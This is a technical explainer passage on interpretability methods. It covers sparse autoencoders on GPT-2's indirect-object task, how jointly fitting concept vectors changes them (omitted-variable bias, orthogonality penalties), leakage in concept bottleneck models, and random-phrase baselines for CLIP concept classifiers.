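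Editing with an SAE is harder because its entries are not labeled. For each prompt, a search algorithm chose which entries to remove and which to add to bring the activation as close as possible to the transplanted one. This favored the SAEs, since the algorithm could choose different entries for each prompt. Even so, exchanging up to six entries of a task-trained SAE could change the order and, to a small extent, the other name. The general SAEs often required exchanging 32 or more.

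As a baseline, the researchers trained SAEs on the task with the dictionary directions frozen at their random starting values. These did much worse than the ordinary task-trained SAEs but about as well as the general ones. So directions learned from web text were no more useful than random ones for editing these three attributes.

The task-trained SAEs did better in a follow-up post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024). The researchers called their first comparison unfair because they had hardly tuned the SAEs. When they improved the training and used a newer design, the gated SAE, exchanging two entries worked almost as well as swapping one chosen vector for another. Top-k SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active entries for each activation, did even better in most cases with $k=3$. In the 2025 version, Makelov and colleagues rate gated and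 top-k SAEs as competitive with the chosen concepts on this task, but not the original design or the SAEs trained on web text.

Human knowledge of the task helped the SAEs catch up. The SAEs' training prompts varied in little besides the three attributes and a few objects and places. The researchers set $k=3$ because they believed that three attributes matter. For the other designs, they selected the SAEs whose edits came closest to the transplanted activations, and making those transplants requires knowing which attribute to change. The result shows that an SAE can find equally useful concepts once people have narrowed the data to the right task. A recent survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), still recommends starting with a supervised probe when the target is already known.

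Equal control also didn't mean that the SAEs had found the same concepts. Many entries responded to groups of names. Makelov and colleagues describe one that was active when the other name began with "E" and, in ordinary text, just before words beginning with "E". Restricting the search to entries that matched the three attributes made the edits less accurate. Gated SAEs were better for editing than the original design, but their entries resembled the chosen vectors slightly less. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* suggests this may be because the chosen vectors miss some structure. If so, the tests of sufficiency and necessity were not sensitive enough to detect it.

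### Names that the SAE missed and an attribute that it split

The queries of the name mover from the attention test contain both the other name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the SAEs found entries for most of the other names and few of the repeated ones, a problem Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion.

A name counted as found if an entry had an F1 score of at least 0.5 for it. F1 combines precision, the share of prompts activating the entry that contain the name in that role, with recall, the share of prompts containing the name in that role that activate the entry. Makelov and colleagues tried sparsity penalties across a hundredfold range and dictionaries of up to 8,192 entries. They report finding at most 10% of the repeated names with any setting, but 85% of the other names with the best settings.

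The chosen vectors helped to locate the cause, as the vectors for the other name were slightly longer on average. As the researchers subtracted a larger fraction of these vectors from the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. A plausible explanation, as in the earlier two-coordinate example, is that minimising reconstruction error favours the larger part of an activation, even if the smaller part matters as much for the output. But length may not fully explain the gap, because in simulations with random vectors of matching lengths, it appeared for entries with F1 scores above 0.9 but faded at lower thresholds.

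The order attribute had the opposite problem. It has only two values, but the SAEs used ten or more entries for it. Each entry was active on a small group of prompts, and these groups had no recognisable meaning. SAEs with different random seeds or training data found entries that were more alike than chance would predict, so the over-splitting wasn't just a response to noise in one training run.

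Makelov and colleagues reproduced over-splitting with artificial activations drawn from two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The obvious description has two entries, one for each cloud. But a randomly constructed SAE with 1,000 entries had a lower training loss than the best two-entry SAE at every penalty they tried. More data or a different penalty might therefore not recover the human concept. The researchers do not call this a failure, since a two-valued attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the model's activations.

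### How much depended on the right list

The three attributes came from Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same task. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of attributes mattered a great deal. When they instead used the first, second and third names in the sentence, which seem an equally natural choice, the same kind of sum approximated the model badly.

A list of the three names in order, such as "Mary, John, John", contains exactly the same information as a list of which name is repeated, which is the other, and which came first. An unrestricted readout would therefore rate both lists as equally complete. The problem is probably that a sum of separate contributions from the three names can't represent their order, as the four possible prompts with two names show.

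| First name | Second name | Third name | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | John | John | other name first |
| John | Mary | Mary | other name first |
| Mary | John | Mary | repeated name first |
| John | Mary | John | repeated name first |

In the top two rows together, Mary and John each appear once in every position, and the same is true of the bottom two. With one vector for each name in each position, the reconstructions of the top two prompts must add up to the same total as those of the bottom two. The reconstructions therefore can't contain one order vector in both top prompts and a different one in both bottom prompts. The order is a relation between names, since it depends on whether the third name matches the first or the second, and GPT-2 Small has already computed it by the time the name movers act. Someone who listed what is visible in the sentence, without knowing how the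 model processes it, could easily have chosen the list of names and positions, which fails.

A third list was more flexible than the original. It had a vector for each combination of the other name and the order, and one for each combination of the repeated name and the order, so "Mary, coming first" and "Mary, coming second" could have unrelated vectors. It could reproduce the original list by adding half of the order vector to each name's vector, since the halves sum to the full order vector.

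The activations rebuilt from the fitted vectors were almost the same as before, and changing the order shifted the names' vectors in roughly the direction of the original order vectors. The model mostly represents names and order separately, which supports the original list, even though the extra freedom could have revealed that order works differently for different names.

Other lists of concepts are possible. For example, one could describe each name by a vector for its typical gender plus a small correction for the individual name, and rebuild the same activations. The researchers tried this and saw no benefit, but they acknowledge that fundamentally different lists might pass their tests equally well. Other researchers had already worked out which attributes the model uses, and the study shows that three chosen attributes are enough for one templated task in one small model.

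### Attempts on other tasks

The 2025 version adds two small tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1712 to the year 17", where the next number should be larger than 12. Makelov and colleagues edited the starting year in the outputs of seven heads by exchanging two entries of an SAE trained on the task. The predictions matched those from transplanted activations 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. This result is evidence only about discovered concepts, because they did not report an edit with chosen ones.

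The second task does test chosen concepts, in a four-layer model trained on simple stories. Each prompt describes a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ends with the statement that the child "really loved both". The researchers measured how often the right animal scored highest among the six animals in the data. When they transplanted activations from a prompt with a different animal, the new animal scored highest 77.1% of the time. When they instead swapped the chosen concepts' averaged vectors, it scored highest 73% of the time, and accuracy for the sport fell only from 85.5% to 82.8%. Swapping up to eight entries of an SAE trained on the model's general training data had a smaller effect than swapping those vectors.

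So the method works for another model and another pair of attributes, but the researchers wrote the template themselves and knew from the start what varied in it. They concede that both tasks are somewhat contrived, and that identifying good attributes takes more effort as tasks become more complex. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Controlling Open-Ended Text Generation*, by Makelov, Monson and Adebayo, proposes tests for text without a fixed template, but these are for SAEs and not for lists of chosen concepts. For chosen concepts in open-ended tasks, Makelov and colleagues suggest starting by generating many concept vectors automatically.

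## How fitting concepts together changes them

Makelov and colleagues could compute their vectors by simple averaging because the names and their order varied independently in their prompts. Concepts in ordinary data rarely vary independently. For example, most photographs with visible sky show outdoor scenes, and most faces with a moustache are men's. When concepts occur together, including one in the list or leaving it out changes the vectors fitted for the others.

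### Averaging and least squares

Averaging subtracts the overall average activation from the average activation for each label. For a concept that is either present or absent, the concept vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, often called a difference of means. As Makelov and colleagues note, this vector doesn't depend on which other concepts are on the list. With enough data, it shrinks to zero exactly when no linear classifier can predict the label from the activation better than always giving the same answer.

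This doesn't guard against concepts that the network doesn't represent if they correlate with ones it does. Suppose a layer records only whether a photograph is outdoors, on an axis of length 1. Half of the photographs are outdoors, and sky is visible in 90% of the outdoor photographs and 10% of the others. Averaging then gives "sky" a vector of length 0.8 along the outdoors axis, although the layer has no separate record of sky.

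Least squares instead chooses all the vectors at once to minimise the total squared reconstruction error. Let $C$ be a table with one row per input and one column per label, containing 1 where the input has the label and 0 elsewhere. ("Sky" and "no sky" count as two labels.) Let $A$ contain the activations, one per row, after subtracting their average. The best vectors are the rows of

$$U^*=(C^\top C)^{+}\,C^\top A .$$

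The product $C^\top A$ adds up the activations for each label. The diagonal of $C^\top C$ counts the inputs with each label, and its other entries count the inputs with each pair of labels. Dividing by the diagonal counts alone would give the simple averages, so the pair counts correct for labels that occur together. The $+$ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if there is one and otherwise gives the smallest of the solutions that fit equally well.

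Makelov and colleagues also derive a form that is easier to interpret. If $P_v$ is the set of inputs with label $v$ and $a_k$ is the centred activation for input $k$, the best vector satisfies

$$u_v^*=\frac{1}{|P_v|}\sum_{k\in P_v}\Big(a_k-\sum_{w}u_w^*\Big),$$

where $w$ runs over the input's labels for the other concepts. Each vector is still an average, but of what is left after subtracting all the other vectors.

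If a concept is independent of the others, the subtracted part has the same average whether the concept is present or absent, so it cancels out of the difference. The two methods then agree, apart from sampling noise.

The difference is clearest when concepts are redundant. Suppose an axis has the value 1 for striped photographs and 0 for the rest, half the photographs are striped, and the list contains both "striped" and "banded" with identical labels. The average activation is 0.5, and averaging gives each label a vector of 0.5. For a striped photograph, the sum is $0.5+0.5+0.5=1.5$ instead of 1, and for an unstriped one it is $0.5-0.5-0.5=-0.5$ instead of 0. The error is always 0.5, the same as with no concepts. Least squares only requires the two vectors to sum to 0.5, and the pseudo-inverse gives 0.25 to each. The reconstruction is then perfect, but the vector for "striped" is half as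 long as it would be without "banded" on the list, just as its Shapley credit was halved in the earlier example.

The separate contributions of nearly redundant concepts are hard to estimate, because only the inputs on which the concepts differ can distinguish them. If two concepts have correlation $\rho$, fitting them together multiplies the sampling variance of each vector by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, compared with uncorrelated concepts. If each concept occurs in half the photographs and the two agree in 90% of them, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the variance is 2.8 times as large. At 99% agreement it is about 25 times as large, because the concepts differ in only 10 of every 1,000 photographs.

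### Three concepts, two of them listed

Least squares can subtract the effect of a concept only if that concept is on the list. Suppose a layer has three axes, which record whether a photograph was taken outdoors ($c_1$), shows sky ($c_2$) and is sunlit ($c_3$). Each concept is present in half of the photographs and moves the activation by 1 along its own axis, so $a=(c_1,c_2,c_3)$. $c_2$ and $c_3$ each equal $c_1$ in 90% of photographs, and they are independent of each other both among outdoor photographs and among indoor ones. People have listed "outdoors" and "sky" but not "sunlit".

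Averaging gives "outdoors" the vector $(1,\,0.8,\,0.8)$, because sky appears in 90% of outdoor photographs and 10% of indoor ones, a difference of 0.8, and the same is true of sunlight. For "sky", the first coordinate is also 0.8, but the third is only 0.64 because sky and sunlight are related only through "outdoors". Of the photographs with sky, $0.9\cdot0.9+0.1\cdot0.1=82\%$ are sunlit, compared with 18% of those without.

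| Concepts in the fit | Vector for "outdoors" | Vector for "sky" |
|---|---|---|
| each one separately | $(1,\ 0.8,\ 0.8)$ | $(0.8,\ 1,\ 0.64)$ |
| "outdoors" and "sky" together | $(1,\ 0,\ 0.8)$ | $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$ |
| all three together | $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$ |

Fitting the two listed concepts together removes each from the other's vector. The vector for "sky" is now exactly right. The vector for "outdoors" still has a sunlight component of 0.8, because sunlight isn't on the list and "outdoors" is the listed concept that best predicts it. The joint fit also reconstructs the activations more accurately, which makes the sunlight component easy to overlook.

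Statisticians call the contamination omitted-variable bias. Suppose the activation is a sum of the true vectors $u_j$ for the listed concepts that are present, plus $u_o$ if an omitted concept $c_o$ is present. Substituting this sum into the least-squares solution gives

$$\hat u_j=u_j+\delta_j\,u_o ,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the coefficient of $c_j$ in the best linear prediction of $c_o$ from all the listed concepts. In the example, the best prediction of sunlight is $0.1+0.8\,c_1+0\,c_2$, so $\delta_1=0.8$ and $\delta_2=0$. The bias disappears if the omitted concept has no effect on the activation, or if the listed concepts can't predict it linearly. With several omitted concepts, each adds its own term.

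The coefficients depend on the whole list. If people list "sky" and "sunlit" but omit "outdoors", the two listed concepts help to predict "outdoors" equally, each with a coefficient of about 0.49. The joint vectors are then $(0.49,\,1,\,0)$ and $(0.49,\,0,\,1)$, so both include some of "outdoors".

Adding a concept to the fit can introduce new contamination. Suppose a layer records hats, accessories and glasses on three axes, hats and glasses are independent coin flips, and "accessory" means a hat or glasses. Averaging gives "hat" the vector $(1,\,0.5,\,0)$, which contains some "accessory" but no glasses. Fitting "hat" and "accessory" together gives $(1,\,0,\,-0.5)$ for "hat" and $(0,\,1,\,1)$ for "accessory". The "hat" vector now has a negative glasses component because, among people wearing an accessory, everyone without a hat wears glasses but only half of those with a hat do. Moving an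 activation along the new "hat" vector would add a hat and partly remove the glasses.

### Forcing concept vectors apart

One can penalise similar vectors directly instead of fitting the concepts jointly. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. In the photograph example, the separately averaged vectors for "outdoors" and "sky" have a cosine of 0.98, even though the axes for the two concepts are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.

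Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, add a penalty for this to the usual objective:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert VV^\top-I\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term measures how badly each concept's label predicts the activations, and minimizing it alone gives the same directions as differences of means. Each row of $V$ is a concept vector of length 1, so the entries of $VV^\top$ are the cosines between pairs of concept vectors. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ removes the ones on the diagonal. The penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between different concepts, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

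The researchers tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, using two image classifiers trained to recognise blond hair. The separately fitted vectors fell into two groups, one for attributes more common among women in the photographs and one for those more common among men. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" had very similar vectors. After 300 rounds of training with the penalty, almost all the vectors were perpendicular. The method worked equally well on artificial bird images in which each type of beak appeared with a particular type of tail 70% of the time.

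Erogullari and colleagues checked whether the vectors still matched their concepts by measuring each vector's AUROC, the chance that a random image with the concept has a higher dot product with the vector than a random image without it. The average AUROC mostly rose a little at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. The AUROC for individual attributes changed more. In one classifier, "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most.

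The results depend heavily on the penalty's weight $\alpha$, which the researchers varied from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. Small penalties slightly improved the average AUROC, and values between about $10^{-4}$ and 1 made the vectors perpendicular without lowering the AUROC. The AUROC fell drastically above that range. When the penalty dominates, almost any set of perpendicular directions satisfies the objective, even if those directions are unrelated to the concepts.

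The new vectors worked better than the originals when Erogullari and colleagues used them to edit activations. In an image generator, moving along the original vector for "necktie" also added moustaches and eyeglasses to some faces, whereas the new vector added mainly the necktie. They give examples of this but no counts. In a second test, which had a known answer, they stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to rely on the stamp. They also added a white box to half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the rest. Removing the original "timestamp" direction from the activations made the classifier only slightly more robust to stamps and much less accurate on clean photographs, because it also removed information about correlated concepts. Removing the new direction left the classifier accurate on both kinds of photograph.

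So the penalty can help with editing, but perpendicular vectors can still be contaminated. The jointly fitted vectors for "outdoors" and "sky", $(1,0,0.8)$ and $(0,1,0)$, are perpendicular, but the first still contains sunlight. Recombining the two separately fitted vectors can't fix this, because the third coordinate is 0.8 times the first in both of them, and therefore in every linear combination of them. Removing sunlight requires information beyond the two labels.

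The AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem either. Ranking photographs by their dot product with the separate vector $(1,\,0.8,\,0.8)$ puts an outdoor photograph above an indoor one 99.99% of the time. The order is wrong only when the outdoor photograph has neither sky nor sunlight and the indoor one has both. So a vector can be excellent for recognising a concept in typical data and still change several other things when someone uses it to edit an activation.

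The penalty can also cause the opposite mistake, because two concepts may really have overlapping directions. If the true vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the concepts occur independently, both averaging and least squares recover them, including their cosine of 0.6. The penalty would push them apart and make both wrong. Such overlaps are expected under superposition, and the three arrows at 120 degrees can't all be made perpendicular to one another. Erogullari and colleagues assume that the layer has many more dimensions than the list has concepts. This makes perpendicular vectors possible, but it doesn't show that the network uses them.

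### A thousand vectors built separately

In practice, how similar separately built vectors are depends on the concepts and the examples. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually large test with 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety, such as honesty, cruelty and admitting uncertainty. They paired each concept with an opposite and had two language models write 1,000 short stories for each side, in pairs that share characters and a starting situation. For each of six language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, they then computed the concept vector as the difference between the average activations for the two sides.

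In one of these models, Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth (as opposed to coldness) has a cosine of 0.943 with the vector for empathy, 0.887 with emotional availability and 0.850 with care. Its median cosine with all 1,035 other concepts is 0.163. The similarities decline gradually, with no gap separating a group of synonyms from the rest. Some broader families of concepts also have similar vectors. For example, the 29 concepts related to cooperation and compromise have an average cosine of 0.76, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size.

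The collection is also much less varied than its size suggests. Scherbakov and colleagues looked for a few directions that could be combined to rebuild all 1,036 vectors in the Qwen model. Four directions account for half of the vectors' total squared length, but reaching 90% takes 46. The direction that accounts for the most runs roughly from bad to good, with exploitation towards the bad end and earning trust towards the good end.

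Even the similar vectors differ by more than noise. The researchers estimated the noise by building each vector twice, from separate halves of the stories, and the distance from each vector to the nearest other concept was at least 2.4 times that estimate. So warmth and empathy have different vectors, but this doesn't explain why the vectors are so similar. The model may represent the two concepts in overlapping directions, or warm characters in the stories may also tend to be empathetic, in which case each vector contains some of the other concept.

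A joint fit could help to separate these explanations, but it would need stories labelled for both concepts, including some with warmth but little empathy. The penalty would push the vectors apart whichever explanation was right. The vectors are now about 19 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.943), and making them perpendicular by turning both equally would turn each by about 35 degrees. The pattern of similarities is almost the same in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, but this does not settle the matter, because all of them read the same stories and a habit of writing warm characters as empathetic would produce the same pattern in each.

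Scherbakov and colleagues tried to remove such confusions when they designed the stories. An earlier study of emotions in a language model compared each emotion with the average of all the others. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that if most of the others are negative, the vector for "calm" mostly separates positive from negative emotions, and its meaning shifts whenever the set of emotions changes. Comparing calm with anxiety in otherwise matched stories keeps the comparison the same. Matched stories therefore separate concepts in the data, as least squares does afterwards, but only from things the writer manages to hold constant. The researchers caution that a high reading for one concept may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

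### Fitting concepts together with the task

These methods all leave the network unchanged. Training a concept bottleneck model also shapes its concept values, and can fit them to the task. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the model's two parts, the concept predictor $g$ and the output predictor $f$.

In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels, while $f$ learns to predict the output from the true labels. The two meet only when the finished model is in use. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the values that $g$ produces, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

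$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{concept loss}.$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches sequential training.

| Training | Error in knee grade (0 to 3) | Birds misclassified | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |

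On the knee task, the training method made little difference. On the bird task, joint training with $\lambda=0.01$ removed most of the gap to the ordinary network's 17.5% error. Koh and colleagues attribute this improvement to the model's freedom to modify the concepts to perform better on the task. The attribute predictions were also slightly more accurate, so these accuracy results show no drawback to joint training.

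A small calculation shows what accuracy can miss. Suppose that the severity of a disease is $y=c+s$, where $c$ is 1 if there is a bone spur and 0 if not, and $s$ is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ depending on an unlisted sign that is independent of spurs. The model sees both on the x-ray, but its only concept is "bone spur", and it passes the concept value $\hat c$ straight on as its prediction. With squared errors, joint training minimises

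$$(\hat c-y)^2+\lambda(\hat c-c)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat c=c+\frac{s}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the value is $-0.25$ or $0.25$ without a spur and $0.75$ or $1.25$ with one. Counting values above 0.5 as "spur" is always correct, but the value also reveals the unlisted sign. The prediction is therefore off by 0.25, instead of the 0.5 it would be off by if the value showed only whether there was a spur. With $\lambda=0.01$, the prediction is off by only about 0.005. The concept accuracy is 100% for every positive $\lambda$.

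This is leakage. It resembles omitted-variable bias in a least-squares fit, except that the omitted concept affects the listed concepts' values instead of their vectors. Leakage can also cause a correction to increase the model's error. If a doctor replaces the value 1.25 with the true label 1, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.5. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* likewise warns that correcting the concepts of a leaky model can make its predictions worse. Corrections did lower the error in Koh and colleagues' knee study, presumably because fixing the model's real mistakes about the concepts helped more than losing any leaked information hurt.

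Sequential training, like joint training, can let a concept's value carry extra information. For example, $g$ might output 0.9 for large bone spurs and 0.6 for small ones because its confidence is lower for small ones, and $f$ can learn to use this difference as a measure of size. Independent training prevents this because $f$ is trained only on true labels.

The labels can also lead to leakage. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy bird attributes by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A network can match such labels by recognising crows, without detecting their wing colour.

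According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), one line of work in 2021 showed that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features. Mahinpei and colleagues followed it up that year, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites their work for two ways a model can do better than its concepts should allow: the concept values can contain extra information, and the task predictor can exploit concepts that are irrelevant to the task.

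### Measuring leakage and limiting it

The simplest measure is the one in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, which defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy anyone could reach from the true concept labels, or zero if the difference is negative. If knowing whether photographs are striped allows at most 93% accuracy at identifying zebras, and a model reaches 97% from a value called "striped", that value must carry other information. But the measure can miss leakage. A model that could reach only 85% without leakage and reaches 92% with it scores zero, because 92% is still below the 93% limit.

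More recent measures use mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Measuring What Matters* describes concept-task leakage as the information that a predicted concept carries about the output beyond what the true label carries, averaged over concepts. In the bone spur example, if spurs and the unlisted sign are each present half the time, the true label carries 0.5 bits about severity and the predicted value carries all 1.5 bits, so the leakage is 1 bit. That holds for any positive $\lambda$, however small the differences between the predicted values. Like the completeness error with an unlimited readout, exact mutual information counts differences that no person would notice.

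A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much information two predicted concepts share with how much their true labels share. If the predicted value for "sky" also encoded "outdoors", this measure would be higher, even if the task needed neither concept.

*Measuring What Matters* applies both measures to four designs. Each was trained once, using discovered concepts rather than human-chosen ones. Concept-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept by a vector instead of a number, and 0.108 for one that represents each concept by a probability distribution. Interconcept leakage rose in the same order. The fourth design scored almost zero on both measures, but only because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the concepts determine the prediction.

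*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses two ways to limit leakage. A hard bottleneck rounds each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on, so 0.75 and 1.25 both become 1. The output can then no longer depend on the model's confidence in a concept. The information bottleneck is a more general principle, under which a representation should keep all the information about a concept (sufficiency) and nothing else (minimality). Ordinary concept training rewards sufficiency but not minimality.

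Another remedy is to restrict how concepts can influence each other and the outputs. The model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* allows only specified influences, which blocks some that make no sense to a person. The paper reports that this reduces leakage.

None of these remedies supplies a missing concept. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, points out that when the list of concepts is incomplete, information the task needs is either lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it. Rounding the bone spur value to 0 or 1 removes the leakage but returns the error to 0.5. Avoiding both problems requires adding the unlisted sign to the list or giving the model a separate channel for it, although *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* also counts what passes through such a channel as leakage.

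## What a better fit with the same concepts shows

Researchers often improve an explanation without changing its list of concepts. They fit the concept vectors jointly instead of separately, or collect more examples, and the same concepts then reconstruct the activations or predict the outputs better. One might naturally infer from the better fit that the vectors are better estimates, and from how much they now explain that the concepts are the right ones.

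If the fit improves with the same concepts, we can often conclude that the vectors are better, but not that the concepts are the right ones, because the list of concepts hasn't changed. Similarly, least squares fits a straight line to a set of points better than someone drawing by eye, even if the points lie on a curve.

### One list, several scores

The photographs from the previous section, where the list contains "outdoors" and "sky" but not "sunlit", give a numerical example of this. Fits are often scored by explained variance, which is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the activations' total variance. Each of the layer's three axes is 0 or 1 equally often, so each has a variance of 0.25 and the total is 0.75.

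Suppose an analyst fits the two vectors separately, which gives $(1,\,0.8,\,0.8)$ for "outdoors" and $(0.8,\,1,\,0.64)$ for "sky", and rebuilds activations by adding their contributions, measured from the average. The "outdoors" vector already accounts for the whole first axis, so what "sky" adds there is pure error, with a variance of $0.8^2\cdot0.25=0.16$. The second axis has the same error with the roles exchanged. On the third axis, "outdoors" leaves a variance of $0.9\cdot0.1=0.09$ unexplained, because sunlight matches it in only 90% of photographs, and the superfluous contribution from "sky" adds $0.64^2\cdot0.25\approx0.10$. The explained variance is

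$$1-\frac{0.16+0.16+0.09+0.10}{0.75}\approx0.32 .$$

The joint fit gives $(1,\,0,\,0.8)$ and $(0,\,1,\,0)$. It matches the first two axes exactly and leaves only the variance of 0.09 on the third unexplained. The explained variance therefore rises to $1-0.09/0.75=0.88$, even though the list of concepts is the same and still lacks sunlight.

If we apply the same fitted vectors to new photographs in which sunlight is independent of the other two concepts, the "outdoors" vector still adds 0.8 of sunlight to every outdoor photograph, but this no longer helps predict sunlight. The error on the third axis is the full variance of sunlight plus the variance of the useless prediction, $0.25+0.8^2\cdot0.25=0.41$, so the explained variance falls to $1-0.41/0.75\approx0.45$. It would have been 0.67 if the "outdoors" vector contained no sunlight.

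| Fit | Original photographs | Sunlight independent |
|---|---|---|
| separate vectors, added | 0.32 | −0.38 |
| "outdoors" and "sky" together | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| all three together | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A negative score means that the rebuilt activations are further off than the plain average would be. The joint vectors did better than the separate ones on both sets of photographs, so they are better estimates, although the list of concepts they cover is incomplete.

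### An edit that works for the wrong reason

An intervention would not settle the matter. Suppose the network's output is the third coordinate of the activation, so it depends only on sunlight. An indoor photograph with neither sky nor sunlight has activation $(0,0,0)$. Adding the jointly fitted vector for "outdoors" changes the activation to $(1,\,0,\,0.8)$ and raises the output from 0 to 0.8. Adding sunlight itself would have raised it by 1. The "outdoors" edit therefore has 80% of the effect of sunlight, even though the output does not depend on whether a photograph was taken outdoors.

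The average output is 0.9 for outdoor photographs and 0.1 for indoor ones, so an analyst might expect the edit to add 0.8, and it adds exactly that. A TCAV score computed with this vector would be 1.0, because a small step along it raises the output for every photograph. Joint fitting also raises the share of the output's variance explained by the rebuilt activations from 0.23 to 0.64, although the output depends on neither of the listed concepts.

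The edit shows that the direction $(1,\,0,\,0.8)$ affects the output, but not that "outdoors" is the right name for what has the effect. To test the name, one would photograph the same scene indoors and outdoors under the same light. The output would stay the same, whereas the edit would predict a change of 0.8. Makelov and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they checked their edits against activations from a sentence with one name replaced.

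### What else can raise a score

The harmless reason for a higher score is lower estimation error. A more flexible decoder, as in the example of the three coins, or leakage in a bottleneck model can also raise the score.

Correlation with something unlisted can greatly raise a score. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. The code released with an earlier method stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers had brackets and quotation marks around them. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%, but it fell to about 59% when Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers alike. Testing on held-out pairs had not exposed the problem because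 those pairs had the same brackets.

Finally, a list of concepts can score well simply because it is long. If a layer has $d$ dimensions, the dot products of an activation with any $d$ linearly independent directions determine the activation exactly. For example, in two dimensions, the dot products of an activation $(x,y)$ with the arbitrary directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ are $c_1=x+y$ and $c_2=x+2y$. We can then recover the activation perfectly from $x=2c_1-c_2$ and $y=c_2-c_1$, whatever concepts the two directions are named after.

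Fewer than $d$ directions can also explain much of the variance, because the coordinates of real activations are correlated. In the original photographs, two directions drawn at random explain 85% of the variance on average with the best linear decoder. About 59% of such pairs beat the 0.88 that "outdoors" and "sky" achieve, so that score is less impressive than it sounds.

### Random words as concepts

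Something similar happens with real image classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. CLIP turns both images and phrases into vectors in one space, so any phrase can serve as a concept vector without labelled photographs. The concept's value for an image is the cosine between their two vectors, and a linear classifier predicts the class from these values. Researchers usually have a language model write the phrases, such as descriptions of a bird's wings or beak.

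In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared such phrases with strings of one to five random English words. On 200 bird species, 512 random strings gave the same accuracy as 512 descriptions from GPT-3, and 256 random strings were not much worse. With 64, the random strings did far worse. Yan and colleagues suggest that the vectors of random phrases are almost perpendicular to one another, so a set with as many phrases as the space has dimensions preserves nearly everything about the image. Similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", lost information when there were many of them but beat random strings when there were few.

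In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) repeated the comparison on five image datasets, using random dictionary phrases and an equal number of phrases that a language model wrote and an algorithm selected for the task. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses all 512 dimensions of their version of CLIP.

| Images | Concepts | Random phrases | Selected phrases | Full vector |
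|---|---|---|---|---|
| objects, 10 classes | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| objects, 100 classes | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| human actions, 101 classes | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| birds, 200 species | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| small pictures, 200 classes | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

On ten kinds of object, meaningful phrases add less than two percentage points. Someone who saw only the 90.9% might conclude that the phrases describe how the classifier tells a cat from a truck. On birds, meaningful phrases add 13 points, which is hard to reconcile with the tie that Yan and colleagues found on the same birds. The two studies chose their phrases and trained their classifiers differently, which may explain the disagreement.

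Beating random phrases is still weak evidence that the selected phrases mean what they say. Yan and colleagues searched their pool for the 32 descriptions most useful for classifying birds and reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for 32 random descriptions from the pool. But when they filled the pool with descriptions of the classes in ImageNet, a general photograph collection, the search reached 60.4%. It had evidently found useful directions even among phrases that weren't written for these birds. Wang and Paschke give examples in which the names are plainly wrong. An ordinary bottleneck model recognised a cat partly through "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", and their own model used "orange streaks" for a kingfisher that had none.

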